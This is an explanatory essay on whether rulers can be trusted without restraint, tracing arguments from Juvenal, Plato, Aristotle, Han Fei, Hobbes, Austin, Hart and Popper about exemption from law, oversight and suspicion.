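# Can Those Who Hold Power Be Trusted Without Restraint?

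## What does it mean to exempt a ruler from restraint?

Political thinkers have disagreed since antiquity about whether the people who govern others need anyone to govern them. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) contrasts two ancient remarks on the question. Glaucon, a character in Plato's *Republic*, says that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. About five centuries later, the Roman poet Juvenal asked *quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, "who will guard the guards themselves?", and clearly thought that nobody could. Hurwicz calls the first view optimistic and the second pessimistic, even cynical.

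In this dispute, a ruler is any person or body with lasting power over others who cannot easily escape it, such as a king, a cabinet, an official or, in some cases, a company. A restraint is anything outside the ruler's will that limits the ruler's actions or penalizes the ruler for them. An exemption frees the ruler from a restraint that binds other people.

Neither remark was originally about constitutions. In Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a long invective against wives, old friends advise a husband to lock his wife indoors. Juvenal answers that someone would then have to watch the warders, because the wife will begin with them. In a longer version of the passage, which an Oxford undergraduate found in a manuscript in 1899, the warders take sexual favours in exchange for their silence, and "participation seals their lips". Modern editors suspect that someone later inserted the famous lines, and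 scholars still argue over the longer version. The scene gives a reason for the warders' failure that the slogan leaves out. The person they watch has something to offer them, and a second set of warders, posted to watch the first, would be open to the same offer. This is the regress of guardians, in which every watcher must be watched in turn, without end. Hurwicz thought that voters could stop it. Nobody in Juvenal's scene proposes to set a guard over the husband, who holds the power, or thinks he does.

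Glaucon's remark comes from a conversation about drink. In Plato's *Republic*, in Paul Shorey's translation (1930), Socrates says that the guardians of an ideal city must abstain from drunkenness, since a guardian is the last person who should lose track of where he is. Glaucon agrees, adding that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Shorey comments that a particle in the Greek stresses what follows from the very meaning of the word, so Glaucon is making something close to a point of definition: a guard who needs guarding has stopped doing the job. Hurwicz reads the line as general confidence in rulers. That reading is fair to Plato's larger case, which rests on the guardians' upbringing, but in this passage Glaucon is supporting a rule that the guardians must obey, even if they should not need anyone to watch them.

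### Three exemptions

A ruler can be exempt from restraint in several senses. Glaucon's guardian, for example, has no minder but is still forbidden to drink. Writers on the subject often conflate three of these senses. A ruler may be exempt from the law's commands, so that acts which are crimes for other people are not crimes for the ruler. A ruler may be exempt from oversight, so that no court, assembly or electorate can check or remove them, whatever the law commands. And a ruler may be exempt from suspicion, in that people assume the ruler will behave well where they would take precautions against a neighbour or a business partner.

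The classic statement of exemption from commands comes from Ulpian, a Roman jurist of the early third century, who wrote that the emperor is free from the laws (*princeps legibus solutus est*). Rüfner's (2009) lecture slides on Roman legal history, *Römische Rechtsgeschichte 2*, trace the sentence to Ulpian's commentary on the Lex Julia et Papia, the marriage legislation of the emperor Augustus. They also give its second half, which says that the empress is not free from the laws but that the emperors grant her the privileges they have themselves. Ulpian may therefore have meant only that certain penalties in the marriage laws did not apply to the emperor. Three centuries later, the emperor Justinian's compilers placed the sentence in the first book of the *Digest*, their anthology of legal writing, where it reads as a general principle.

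An older document suggests that the exemption was once narrow. The *Law on Vespasian's Imperium*, which set out the emperor Vespasian's powers around AD 70, frees him from the laws and popular resolutions that had not bound Augustus, Tiberius or Claudius. Basing the exemption on these precedents implies that other laws did bind him.

Justinian also gave the wider claim a historical basis, writing in 530 that the Roman people had transferred all their authority and power to the emperor by an ancient law, the *lex regia* or "royal law". Modern scholars deny that any such law existed in the form he described and regard it as a late Roman invention meant to explain how a republic had become a monarchy. Medieval lawyers took it seriously, however, and drew opposite conclusions from it. Early commentators, including Irnerius, held that the people had given up their power permanently. Azo of Bologna,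 writing around 1200, thought that the people had kept their power even while transferring it. Both sides accepted that the emperor held supreme power but disagreed over whether anyone could take it back, which is a dispute about oversight.

The Danish King's Law of 1665 is probably the fullest written exemption of a ruler from restraint in European history. Peder Schumacher drafted most of its forty articles for Frederick III, to whom the estates of Denmark had ceded absolute power after a ruinous war with Sweden. The king stood above all human laws and had no judge but God. He could make law, declare war and govern the church, and he could not swear an oath to his subjects, since a free and absolute king could not be bound by them. Anyone who proposed a change to the King's Law committed treason. The king still had to worship according to the Lutheran confession, keep Denmark and Norway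 undivided, pass on the royal power undiminished, and respect property, but no one on earth was entitled to hold him to these duties.

There is a good deal of truth in the sceptic's argument that a duty nobody can enforce is no restraint, and that exempting a ruler from oversight therefore exempts him from all other restraints too. But a published rule can still have some effect without a judge, because ministers can cite it when they hesitate to carry out an order and subjects can tell from it that the king has broken his word. The Danish rules could have little of this effect at first, since the crown did not publish the King's Law until 1709.

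The divine right of kings also exempts a ruler from accountability, the duty to answer to someone who can punish or remove him. Its defenders taught that a monarch's right to rule comes from God, so no parliament, pope or people may judge or depose him. The doctrine does not by itself claim unlimited power, and a king by divine right could have heavy obligations to God and to his subjects. Medieval kings had similar obligations, but the Church claimed authority to decide whether a king was keeping to natural law, and it could excommunicate him or declare him deposed. After the Reformation, the obligations largely survived, but in much of Europe the Church lost the power to enforce them.

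Sir Edward Coke, chief justice under James I, reported a 1607 exchange with the king that shows the difference between the two exemptions. Coke told James that the law was the measure by which courts tried his subjects' cases. James took offence because this would put him under the law, which he said it was treason to affirm. Coke replied by quoting the medieval jurist Bracton, who held that no man stands above a king, though God and the law both do. Taken literally, Bracton's formula exempts the king from oversight but not from commands.

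The modern ideal of the rule of law is stricter. It requires that public and general laws bind everyone in a political community, including its rulers, and that independent courts apply those laws. It differs from rule by law, in which a ruler governs other people through laws but is not bound by them. The rule of law rejects exemption from commands outright, and it leaves little room for exemption from oversight, because a court that applies the law to a ruler is a check on that ruler. A ruler who keeps the law only out of goodwill does not satisfy the ideal. A Roman imperial pronouncement of 429 declared that submitting the emperor's office to the laws was a greater thing than power itself, but an emperor who submitted voluntarily could later change his mind.

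Exemption from suspicion is harder to find in legal texts, because it concerns what people believe about the ruler. The King's Law nearly enacted it by requiring subjects to consider the king "the most perfect and supreme person on the Earth". More often, people assume it without saying so. Someone who would never lend money without a contract may think it insulting to ask what would happen if a minister lied. The opposing rule, the symmetry assumption, is that rulers and ruled have the same motives unless someone shows a difference.

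An argument for one exemption seldom supports the others. A lawyer may think some court must be free from review, because appeals have to end somewhere, without thinking its judges are better than other people. A citizen may believe a queen is a saint and still want laws to bind her, because saints make mistakes and the crown will pass to her heirs.

### Kinds of restraint

Restraints vary at least as much as exemptions do, and a ruler who escapes one kind often remains subject to another.

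| Restraint | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set beforehand | It rules out an option before the ruler acts | Danish kings after 1665 had no right to divide the realm |
| Shared decision | The ruler needs someone else's agreement | Medieval Iberian kings shared power with assemblies called Cortes |
| Review | Someone examines the act afterwards and can undo it or order redress | Roman subjects could not sue the emperor, but they could sue the treasury |
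| Punishment | The ruler pays a personal price | Romans of the Republic could put magistrates on trial after their terms ended |
| Removal | The ruler loses office | In an example from Hurwicz, voters throw out supervisors who tolerate corrupt subordinates |
| The subject's power to leave | People take themselves out of the ruler's reach | A merchant moves his family and trade to another city |

Unlike the other restraints, the power to leave belongs to the subject and needs no institution. Rulers have still understood its value. In October 1660, when negotiations with the Danish estates had stalled, Frederick III ordered the gates of Copenhagen shut so that nobody could leave without permission from both him and the mayor. The city's burghers pressed the nobles hard, backed by the threat of force, and under this pressure the estates agreed to make him absolute. The definition of a ruler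 mentions escape because people who can leave are harder to control. A shopkeeper has little lasting power over customers who can shop across the street, whereas the only employer in a remote town has a great deal of power over its workers.

Restraints also differ in when they take effect. Limits and shared decisions can stop an act before it happens. Review, punishment and removal come afterwards, so they deter a ruler only as far as the ruler expects them and cares. They do least when the ruler will soon leave office anyway, or when one act causes harm that no court can repair. But they leave the ruler more discretion, meaning the range of choices a ruler may make without anyone else's permission, and a government needs some discretion to respond to a flood or an invasion.

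Most restraints depend on other people, so Juvenal's worry applies to them. An assembly can sell its consent, and a court can take bribes. A few restraints are purely physical, and Hurwicz gives two examples. Spikes slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, and some tribes in what is now Washington state had a custom of leaving an offender without a boat on an island too far out to swim ashore. Neither restraint needs an honest guard while it works, but somebody still has to install the spikes and could remove them.

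Immunity from suit or prosecution removes only some of the restraints in the table. An official whom no court may punish can still lose an election. It is therefore usually more accurate to say which restraint a ruler lacks than to call the ruler "unrestrained".

### Trusting and relying

Two people may both expect a judge to refuse a bribe, but for different reasons. One knows the judge hopes to become attorney general and that a scandal would end her career. The other thinks she is honest. The first person relies on her incentives, while the second trusts her.

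In his account of enforcement, Hurwicz separates a person's legal moves from the illegal ones, and counts enforcement as successful when the illegal moves are less attractive. Penalties and rewards can achieve this, and so can the person's own ethical standards, if they rule out corruption. Hurwicz coined the name "intervenors" for guardians who hold such standards and also have the power and inclination to keep others in line. He says such people are perhaps rare, but they exist. On his reading, Glaucon assumed that all guardians are intervenors.

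A simple inequality makes the difference plain. Let *b* be what an official would gain from a corrupt act, *p* the chance that someone catches her, and *L* what she then loses. Let *c* stand for her own aversion to doing wrong, measured in the same units. If she weighs these things coolly, she stays honest when

*c* + *pL* > *b*.

Suppose the bribe is worth 10,000, dismissal would cost her 200,000, and the chance of discovery is one in ten. The expected loss is 20,000, so even an official with no conscience (*c* = 0) would refuse the bribe. Her employers can rely on her without trusting her. If the penalty is removed, *pL* falls to zero, and she refuses only if her own aversion outweighs 10,000. Trusting her without restraint therefore means betting that *c* alone will exceed *b* for every temptation she faces in office.

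The inequality leaves out mistakes. Glaucon's drunken guard might be perfectly loyal and still let the enemy in, so anyone who leaves a ruler unrestrained is betting on the ruler's judgement as well as motives. Because loyal people make mistakes, it is also consistent to trust someone and restrain them. The members of a club may trust their treasurer completely and still have the accounts audited every year, because an audit catches honest errors and protects the treasurer from rumours. Anyone who argues that she needs no audit has to give a reason beyond her trustworthiness, such as the cost of the audit or the offence it would cause.

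It is hard to find good evidence that an official can be trusted without restraint. Under strong restraint, officials behave alike whether or not they have a conscience, so twenty clean years under close supervision are weak evidence of what an official would do once the supervision stopped. A clean record is better evidence when the official had something to gain and good reason to think that nobody would find out, but outsiders are least likely to have any record of those occasions.

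## Does a wise and good ruler need restraint?

Plato's *Statesman*, in Harold North Fowler's translation (1925), gives a much fuller argument for leaving a good ruler unrestrained than the one Glaucon hints at. In it, an unnamed visitor from the Greek city of Elea and a young namesake of the philosopher Socrates try to define the true statesman. The visitor starts from the premise that ruling, like medicine, is a form of knowledge. A doctor is a doctor because he knows how to make patients better, whether or not he is rich, follows written rules or has the patient's consent. Likewise, the visitor reasons, a government is genuine only if its rulers know how to rule, with or without laws and whether or not their subjects consent.

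Very few people could have this knowledge. The visitor's companion remarks that a city of a thousand men could not produce fifty first-rate draughts players, and ruling is far harder than a board game. No assembly, whether of the rich or of everybody, will ever master ruling, so the right government must be rule by one person or a handful.

Law is a poor substitute for such a ruler because it gives everyone the same instruction, while people differ and circumstances change. The visitor compares it to a stubborn and ignorant man who lets nobody question his orders, even when someone has found a better way. Athletic trainers set whole classes the same exercises because they cannot attend to each body, and lawmakers write general rules because they cannot sit beside each citizen for life. If a doctor went abroad, left written instructions, and came home early to find that conditions had changed,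 it would be ridiculous to hold him to his own note. The visitor thinks it equally ridiculous to hold a true statesman to the law. Such a ruler may even kill or banish citizens, if he acts with knowledge and justice and leaves the city better than he found it. The young man accepts nearly all of this but calls the idea of government without laws "a hard saying".

Plato illustrates the point with a satire. People grow tired of doctors and ship's captains and decide to control them. An assembly in which anyone may speak votes on rules for treating diseases and steering ships, and inscribes them on tablets. Each year a lottery picks the people who will command the ships and treat the sick by these rules, and at the end of the year a court, also drawn by lot, tries them for any departure from the rules. Anyone who investigates medicine or navigation independently faces prosecution for corrupting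 the young, which plainly alludes to the trial of Socrates. The visitor's companion says that this system would destroy every art and that the ban on inquiry would keep the arts from ever recovering.

If the ruler is an expert in the required sense, the conclusion follows. The visitor says that wise rulers cannot err as long as they dispense justice with knowledge, which is nearly true by definition. But he never answers the complaints that open the satire, that doctors take bribes from patients' enemies to kill them and that captains leave their passengers stranded on shore. He shows that one clumsy remedy would ruin medicine, but he ignores milder ones, such as having doctors investigate other doctors. Much of the ruin in his story also comes from the ban on research, which a city could drop while keeping the annual trials.

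The visitor does not recommend the exemption for any ruler his audience is likely to meet. He says that cities, unlike beehives, do not produce kings who are visibly superior in body and mind from the start, so people have to come together and write laws. Nobody may then break those laws, on pain of death, because they rest on long experience, and someone who breaks them for gain and without knowledge does more harm than the rigid rules would. The visitor calls this the second-best course. He describes a tyrant as a ruler who acts from desire and ignorance but tells his subjects the same thing the true statesman does, that he must do what is best even against the written law. The *Statesman* later ranks monarchy under good laws as the best of the six ordinary forms of government, and monarchy without law as the most oppressive.

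Fisher (2022) argues that the true statesman's task in the dialogue is to help citizens govern themselves rather than to be the city's master. On that reading, the exemption covers much less.

### Why Plato restrained his own guardians

The rulers of the *Republic* are Plato's closest equivalent to the experts of the *Statesman*, and he restricts them with rules. They own nothing beyond bare necessities and may not even handle gold or silver. They eat together like soldiers in camp, their only wage is enough food for the year, and anyone may walk into their quarters. Socrates explains that hunger or bad habits can make a sheepdog attack the flock like a wolf, and that the guardians, who are stronger than the other citizens, might turn on them in the same way. He says a good education would be the best safeguard, but when Glaucon replies that the guardians have had one, Socrates tells him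 not to be too sure.

The schooling Plato prescribes for the guardians strengthens their aversion to wrongdoing, and his property rules reduce what they could gain from it, since a guardian who cannot own anything has little use for a bribe. But he sets almost no penalties for wrongdoing. No outside court can try the ruling guardians and no assembly can dismiss them, so if they relax the property rules for themselves, nobody outside their ranks has the standing to object.

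Plato is more pessimistic in the *Laws* (trans. R. G. Bury, 1926), probably his last work. The main speaker, an old Athenian, tells a story about the god Cronos, who knew that any human being with unaccountable control of human affairs becomes full of pride and injustice. Cronos therefore appointed spirits to rule over people, just as people, and not oxen, rule over oxen. Cities no longer have such spirits, so the Athenian wants them to obey the nearest equivalent, reason in the form of law. He would make magistrates servants of the laws and give the highest office to whoever obeys the laws best. An earlier passage compares giving a soul too much power to giving a ship too much sail.

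The Athenian still accepts the principle behind the *Statesman*, that a person born able to grasp the truth would need no laws, because no law ranks above knowledge. But in Benjamin Jowett's translation, in *The Complete Plato*, he says that such a mind exists nowhere, "or at least not much". Even someone who understood the public good would become greedy and put his private interest first if he held unaccountable power. The *Statesman* settles for law because the expert hardly ever appears, and the *Laws* adds that power would corrupt him if he did. Plato kept some hope for a ruler who would not be corrupted, since the Athenian also says that the best constitution begins only where the greatest power meets wisdom and temperance in one man. In that passage, however, he wants the powerful man to help a true lawgiver found a city.

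### Aristotle's two answers

Plato's pupil Aristotle argued both sides in Book III of the *Politics* (in English at the Internet Classics Archive). He says that if one person's virtue and political ability are beyond comparison with everyone else's, laws made for equals do not fit that person. Such people "are themselves a law". Anyone who tried to legislate for them would get the answer the lions gave in a fable. When the hares demanded equality, the lions apparently asked where their claws and teeth were. Democracies dealt with overly powerful men by ostracism, a temporary banishment, and Aristotle allows that this can be roughly just when a man's strength lies in his wealth or his friends. But he thinks nobody would say that a city should banish a man of outstanding virtue, and that making such a man a subject would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. He concludes that the only course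 left is for everyone to obey him gladly, for life.

The case for law begins with the claim that passion sways every human soul but not the law. In Aristotle's words, "The law is reason unaffected by desire". He then reports a reply to Plato's comparison of rulers to doctors. A doctor earns his fee by curing the patient and has no reason to depart from good practice out of friendship, whereas magistrates do many things out of spite and partiality. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor would rather trust a medical textbook. Doctors who fall ill also call in other doctors, because they do not trust their judgement in their own case. Plato's analogy assumes what is in dispute, that the ruler wants what is good for the subjects as a doctor normally wants the patient to recover.

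Aristotle also weakens Plato's contrast between rigid law and the flexible expert. He points out that the law can leave hard cases to trained officials, and that people can amend it as experience suggests. He mentions that Egyptian doctors could change a treatment after the fourth day, but did so at their own risk before then. This rule gave doctors discretion while holding them responsible for rash changes. But law doesn't keep passion out of government if the rich or the poor write it in their own interest.

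Aristotle thinks that among people who are alike and equal, nobody should be lord of all, however good he is. But if one person or family surpasses all the others together, that person or family should hold supreme power permanently. This condition is very hard to meet, because he also thinks that ordinary people who pool their judgement can do better than a few good men, just as a dinner to which many contribute can be better than one provided by a single person. In Book VII he adds that rulers so far above their subjects are not easy to find, and concludes that citizens should take turns ruling.

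### Virtuous kings and middling ones

Chinese thinkers disagreed about this in much the same way. Confucius (551–479 BC) thought that a ruler governs better by character than by punishment. In the *Analects*, a collection of his sayings, he warns that punishments teach people to dodge the law without feeling shame, while virtue and ritual lead them to correct themselves. He told a nobleman who proposed to execute wrongdoers that a gentleman's virtue is like the wind and the people's is like grass, which bends when the wind blows over it. Confucians still held that ritual bound the ruler and that his ministers had a duty to object when he went wrong. But they placed most of their hope in the ruler himself, and took as their models Yao and Shun, two legendary sage kings.

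Han Fei, a member of the ruling house of the state of Hán who died in 233 BC, thought this hope was useless as a plan for government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* describes the current of thought he belonged to as unconcerned with the morality of rulers or ruled. Its thinkers expected people to stay selfish, so they wanted government to run on impersonal standards.

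In chapter 40 of the *Han Feizi*, Han Fei replies to the admirers of sage kings. A critic has objected that a powerful position merely helps a wicked ruler do more harm, like wings on a tiger. Han Fei answers that sages like Yao and Shun and tyrants like Jie and Zhou each appear only once in a thousand generations. Nearly all rulers are middling, and they keep order if they hold on to the law and their position but lose it if they let them go. Giving up law to wait for a Yao therefore means a thousand generations of disorder for one of order, while keeping the law and risking a Jie means the reverse. He compares this to a courier service, which doesn't need the finest charioteer of antiquity if fresh horses stand ready every fifty *li* (about twenty kilometres), because ordinary drivers can then cover a thousand *li* in a day.

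The thousand-to-one ratio is rhetorical, and the argument would hold with a much less extreme one. It requires only that most rulers are neither saints nor monsters, and that routine institutions work tolerably under them. *A mediocre ruler must rule*, a 2025 article on Han Fei, treats this observation as the key to his whole theory of rulership. The same chapter of the *Hán Fēizĭ* tells of a pedlar who boasts that nothing can pierce his shields and that his spears can pierce anything, until someone asks what happens when his spear strikes his shield. In Stanford University's Chinese text, the moral is that worth, which nothing can forbid, and positional power, which forbids everything, cannot both be supreme.

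Han Fei opposed limits on kings and wanted a stronger monarch, with laws to control ministers and subjects. Yet *Submerged by Absolute Power* (Pines, 2013) argues that he saw the ruler's own inadequacy as the main threat to the throne. His solution was to give the ruler almost no personal part in policy, which hands real authority to the ministers he kept warning against. An average ruler who tires of the law can also change it, and Han Fei gives nobody the right to stop him.

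### Finding, replacing and correcting a good ruler

Daniel Bell, a Canadian philosopher then teaching at Tsinghua University in Beijing, updated the case for rule by the able and virtuous in *The China Model* (2015). As Tongdong Bai summarizes the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bell thinks that most voters know little about politics and have little reason to learn, and that elections neglect outsiders, such as foreigners whom a country's climate policy will harm. Bell proposes democracy at the local level, experiments at the middle levels, and at the top a meritocracy that selects leaders by examination, long training and the judgement of their peers. He wants the rule of law and free speech to restrain these leaders from corruption, but voters could not remove them. He thinks this system requires one-party rule, because able people will not go through long training without some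 guarantee of reward. Bai replies that they need only have decent work available while their party is out of power.

Any such scheme needs a way to recognise a good ruler. In the *Book of Documents*, one of the Confucian classics, the ruler Yao tests Shun as a possible successor. Yao hears that Shun has brought harmony to a difficult family, and gives him two daughters in marriage to see how he treats them (translation used in a seminar at Clare Hall, Cambridge, 2024). The test was sensible, but Shun knew who his father-in-law was, so his good conduct doesn't prove that he would behave well unsupervised. A ruler known to admire virtue also attracts people who can imitate it. Around 316 BC, King Kuai of Yan gave up his throne to his minister Zizhi, who, according to Han Fei, had won him over by pretending not to want it. Kuai died in the civil war that followed.

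Bell's selectors have the same difficulty. The National Interest's *Beijing Bull* notes, as Bell acknowledges, that personal relationships, corruption and factional fighting also decide who rises in Chinese politics. ChinaFile's *A New Book Praises China's Governance Model, But Overlooks Its Politics* discusses his theory alongside the August 2015 explosion at the port of Tianjin. Within days, the authorities detained the head of the national work-safety agency, a former vice-mayor of Tianjin, for offences that in party language mean graft. He had reached national office through the kind of screening that Bell admires. ChinaFile concedes that corruption may not explain all the lapses in regulation, and one official cannot refute a system of selection, since elections produce crooks too.

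A Platonist can reply that better judges would choose better rulers. Aristotle considers this view, noting that people who know geometry are the ones to choose a geometrician. But somebody then has to choose the judges, and Juvenal's regress begins again. One way to avoid the regress is Aristotle's point that users can sometimes judge a product better than its maker. The person who lives in a house knows more about its faults than the builder, and the guest is a better judge of the dinner than the cook. Subjects can likewise tell a good deal about a government without being able to govern. They are less able to judge decisions whose results come late, such as a bad pension law that may not hurt anyone for thirty years.

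Bell also turns to the people, concluding that only a referendum, held perhaps every fifty years, could settle whether they support his system. Bai asks why education could not teach voters to value a mixture of meritocracy and democracy at the top, if it can teach them to value a pure meritocracy there.

Even a perfectly chosen ruler lasts only one lifetime. Aristotle thinks it "too much to ask of human nature" that a king who could leave power to his children would decline to do so. Elsewhere in the *Laws*, Plato says that the sons of excessively rich monarchs turn out badly because of the life they lead. In legend, Yao passed over his own son for Shun, but Han Fei detested the story. As Pines explains, he thought that abdication in favour of a worthier man undermined the political stability on which everything else depended. In the *Republic*, Plato has children moved between classes according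 to their ability, yet he still expects the city to decay. Wise as they are, the guardians will eventually misjudge the proper season for breeding, and a worse generation will inherit both their office and their freedom from outside control.

Even a good ruler will make mistakes and has to find out about them. Plato's doctor can examine his patient, but the king of a million people depends on reports, usually written by people who depend on him. When a duke asked Confucius whether a single saying could ruin a state, he cited a ruler's remark that the one pleasure of ruling is that nobody contradicts him. If the ruler is wrong and nobody objects, Confucius said, that comes close to ruining the state. Ministers therefore had a duty to object, but the ruler still decided whether to listen and what would happen to them. Through elections, courts and newspapers, a ruler gets bad news he hasn't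 asked for. He also gets false alarms, which are part of what Plato feared from juries that try navigators. But a ruler wise enough to deserve exemption from restraint would know how easily he could be deceived, and would have reason to keep some of these sources beyond his power to silence.

### Popper's question

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), argued that Plato had misdirected political theory by asking who should rule. Answers such as "the best" or "the wisest" are hard to dispute but don't help when the wrong people gain power. Popper thought that rulers had rarely been above average in morals or intelligence, and often below it. He proposed asking instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. This is worst-case design, and it applies even if most rulers are not bad. For Popper, the most important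 thing about a democracy is that the governed can dismiss their government without bloodshed.

A Platonist can answer that institutions depend on the people who run them. Popper admitted this, comparing institutions to fortresses, which need a good garrison as well as a good design. We therefore still have to ask who should serve as judges, civil servants and voters. Someone also has to decide what counts as damage. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates imagines a pastry-cook prosecuting a doctor before a jury of children, who remember only the bitter medicine and the hunger. Subjects who can dismiss their rulers will likewise sometimes dismiss a good one, and restraints meant for bad rulers also limit what good rulers can do.

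How much that last cost matters depends on the numbers. Let *s* be the share of truly wise people among the rulers to whom a city grants exemption. Let *G* be what a wise ruler achieves with a free hand beyond what restraint would allow, and *D* the extra harm that a free hand lets each of the others do. On average, exemption pays only if

*sG* > (1 − *s*)*D*.

If one exempt ruler in twenty is wise, *G* must be more than nineteen times *D*. A Platonist can fairly reply that schooling and careful selection can raise *s*, and that *G* grows when circumstances change faster than anyone can rewrite the laws. But impostors and heirs lower *s*, and *D* grows with every year a bad ruler stays in power. A ruler whom nobody can remove may stay for life, and may also choose his successor.

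## Must someone at the top go unrestrained?

Popper wanted institutions that limit the damage a bad ruler can do, but the people who run those institutions also have power. Judges who can remove a king are, in that respect, above the king. If they are no better than he is, someone must restrain them too, and Juvenal's worry about corrupt warders grows into an argument that every state contains an unrestrained ruler. It runs as follows:

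1. A ruler keeps within limits only if someone else restrains that ruler.
2. Anyone who can restrain a ruler is also a ruler.
3. Restraint runs in one direction, so nobody can restrain the people who restrain him, either directly or through others.
4. There are only finitely many people.
5. So at least one ruler has no restraint (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So at least one ruler will not keep within limits (from 1 and 5).

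We can see why step 5 follows by starting with any ruler and asking who restrains him, then who restrains that person, and so on. The chain can't go on forever, because there are only so many people, and it can't loop back, because restraint runs one way. It therefore ends at someone nobody restrains.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Whether the premises are true depends largely on whether "restrain" means to bind by law or to stop in practice. Either can happen without the other, since a law may apply to a ruler whom nobody dares to arrest, and an angry army can stop a ruler who is above the law. Lawyers and philosophers have mostly argued about whether any law can bind a state's highest authority, while economists have asked whether anyone can actually make that authority behave.

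### Nobody can command himself

The French jurist Jean Bodin supplied much of the legal argument in his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), written during his country's religious wars. He defined sovereignty as the absolute and perpetual power of a commonwealth. A sovereign makes law without anyone else's consent, and his own laws cannot bind him, because nobody can give himself an order that he is not free to cancel. Bodin thought a king still had to obey the laws of God and nature, keep his contracts with his subjects and, normally, get their consent to new taxes, but his subjects had no court in which to enforce these duties.

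In *Leviathan* (1651), published two years after the execution of Charles I, Thomas Hobbes argued that trying to put the sovereign under the law leads to a regress. Chapter 29 lists opinions that he thought destroy a state, including the opinion that the sovereign is subject to the civil laws. He defined those laws as the sovereign's own commands, so a sovereign who is subject to them is subject only to himself, which is no subjection at all. Anyone who wants to bind the sovereign more than this must set up a judge with power to punish him. That judge is then the new sovereign, and for the same reason needs a third person to punish him, "and so continually without end".

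In chapter 18, Hobbes argues that subjects cannot even accuse their sovereign of injustice. He imagines people creating a sovereign by an agreement among themselves. The sovereign makes no promise to them, so he cannot break one. Each subject has also authorised everything the sovereign does, so a subject who complains about the sovereign's acts is complaining about his own. Hobbes accepts that a sovereign can commit iniquity, meaning wrong in the eyes of God, but holds that he cannot wrong his subjects in the strict sense.

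Hobbes's argument from authorisation is weak on its own. A client who gives a lawyer power of attorney can surely complain when the lawyer empties her bank account. Hobbes could reply that she can take her complaint to a court, whereas subjects who disagree about whether their sovereign has broken his terms have no judge and can settle it only by fighting. So the argument from authorisation depends on the argument about judges, which in turn depends on his fear of civil war.

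He thought that the worst any government does to its people in general is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war. England had just had one, and he blamed it on the belief that king, Lords and Commons shared the sovereign's powers. In 1642 Charles and Parliament had both claimed command of the militia, and nobody had the authority to decide between them. Later in *Part II*, he even says that a sovereign breaches his duty if he admits to being subject to the civil laws or gives up any of his essential powers, because his subjects would fall back into "the greatest evill that can happen in this life".

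The comparison justifies exemption only if restraint makes civil war much more likely and unrestrained rule is reasonably safe from it. Neither condition is obviously met. In the last chapter of the second part, Hobbes calls rebellion the natural punishment for negligent government, so his sovereign faces a deterrent even without legal restraint. Hobbes also underrated the harm governments can do. The Soviet famine of 1932–33, which Stalin's grain seizures did much to cause, killed more than five million people in peacetime, more than many civil wars have.

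Hobbes left subjects one right, that of self-preservation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constitutionalism*, he thought it incoherent for people to give up this right, because they create a sovereign in order to stay alive. A condemned man may therefore fight his executioner, but the sovereign may still kill him if, in the sovereign's own judgement, the good of the commonwealth requires it.

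In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English legal philosopher John Austin made this argument without the social contract. He defined a law as a command backed by a threat, and a sovereign as a person or body whom most of a society habitually obeys and who does not habitually obey anyone else. A legal limit on the sovereign would have to be a command from someone higher, who would then be the real sovereign. If a law limited that sovereign too, Austin said, the series of sovereigns would never end, which he thought absurd. He concluded that no law can limit a sovereign, but he accepted that public opinion could. He called such pressure "positive morality" and denied that it was law.

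### Can rules be supreme?

H. L. A. Hart, who taught jurisprudence at Oxford, argued against Austin's theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagines a country whose people have obeyed a king called Rex for years. When Rex dies and his son, Rex II, issues his first order, nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying the new king. The order is still law, because people accept a rule that gives the eldest son the right to succeed. That rule makes the king a lawmaker, so it cannot merely be one of his commands.

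Rules that confer power can also limit it, without a commander above the ruler. Suppose a constitution requires a two-thirds vote for a new tax. If legislators pass a tax by 55 per cent, they have failed to make a law, much as two people who marry without witnesses may fail to be married. The requirement is not an order, and it carries no threat of punishment. Hart called such limits disabilities, as distinct from duties. Bodin may be right that nobody can command himself, but his point does not apply to these limits because they are not commands.

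Hart thought that every legal system rests on an ultimate rule, the rule of recognition, by which officials tell what counts as law. It exists because judges and other officials use it and criticise one another for departing from it, and no higher rule makes it valid. The search for a higher authority therefore ends in a shared practice, so no one person has to stand at the top.

A follower of Hobbes will ask who decides what the constitution means. If the supreme court has the last word, its judges can read the constitution as they please and seem to be the unrestrained rulers. Hart answered with the example of a scorer in a game, whose rulings are final. Players can still judge the scorer by the scoring rule, and if the scorer ignores it often enough, they are no longer playing the same game and may quit. Some of a court's wrong decisions can stand in the same way, but only while other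 people keep treating its decisions as law.

The legal argument is also invalid, because even if every dispute must end with somebody's decision, it doesn't follow that the same person must make the final decision in all of them, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean that one woman is everyone's mother. A court may have the final say on whether a statute is valid, while the legislature has the final say on how much to spend on the courts. Under Germany's Basic Law of 1949, even the two-thirds majorities that can amend the constitution cannot remove its protection of human dignity.

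Defenders of unlimited sovereignty can fall back on the claim that it belongs to the people as a whole, who could presumably replace any constitution. Bodin distinguished the holder of sovereignty from the government that carries it out. In *De Cive*, Hobbes likewise separates the right to supreme authority from its exercise, because a king may be too young to rule or may prefer to leave business to his ministers. Earlier in the book, he compares a people who appoint a king for a limited time, and keep the right to assemble, to a monarch who has gone to sleep. If the sovereign rarely acts, the legal argument gives no reason to exempt those who govern in the meantime from legal limits. The law could bind every minister, judge and general, and unlimited power would still belong to the people as a whole.

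Britain's Parliament shows how much legal supremacy can differ from practice. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, wrote that what Parliament does "no authority upon earth can undo". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as doubtful that Parliament ever had quite this power, given old common law principles, and adds that parliaments on the British model have typically respected their own constitutional limits. That record is reassuring, but it leaves open why they do so and what would happen if they stopped.

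### The legal game and the true game

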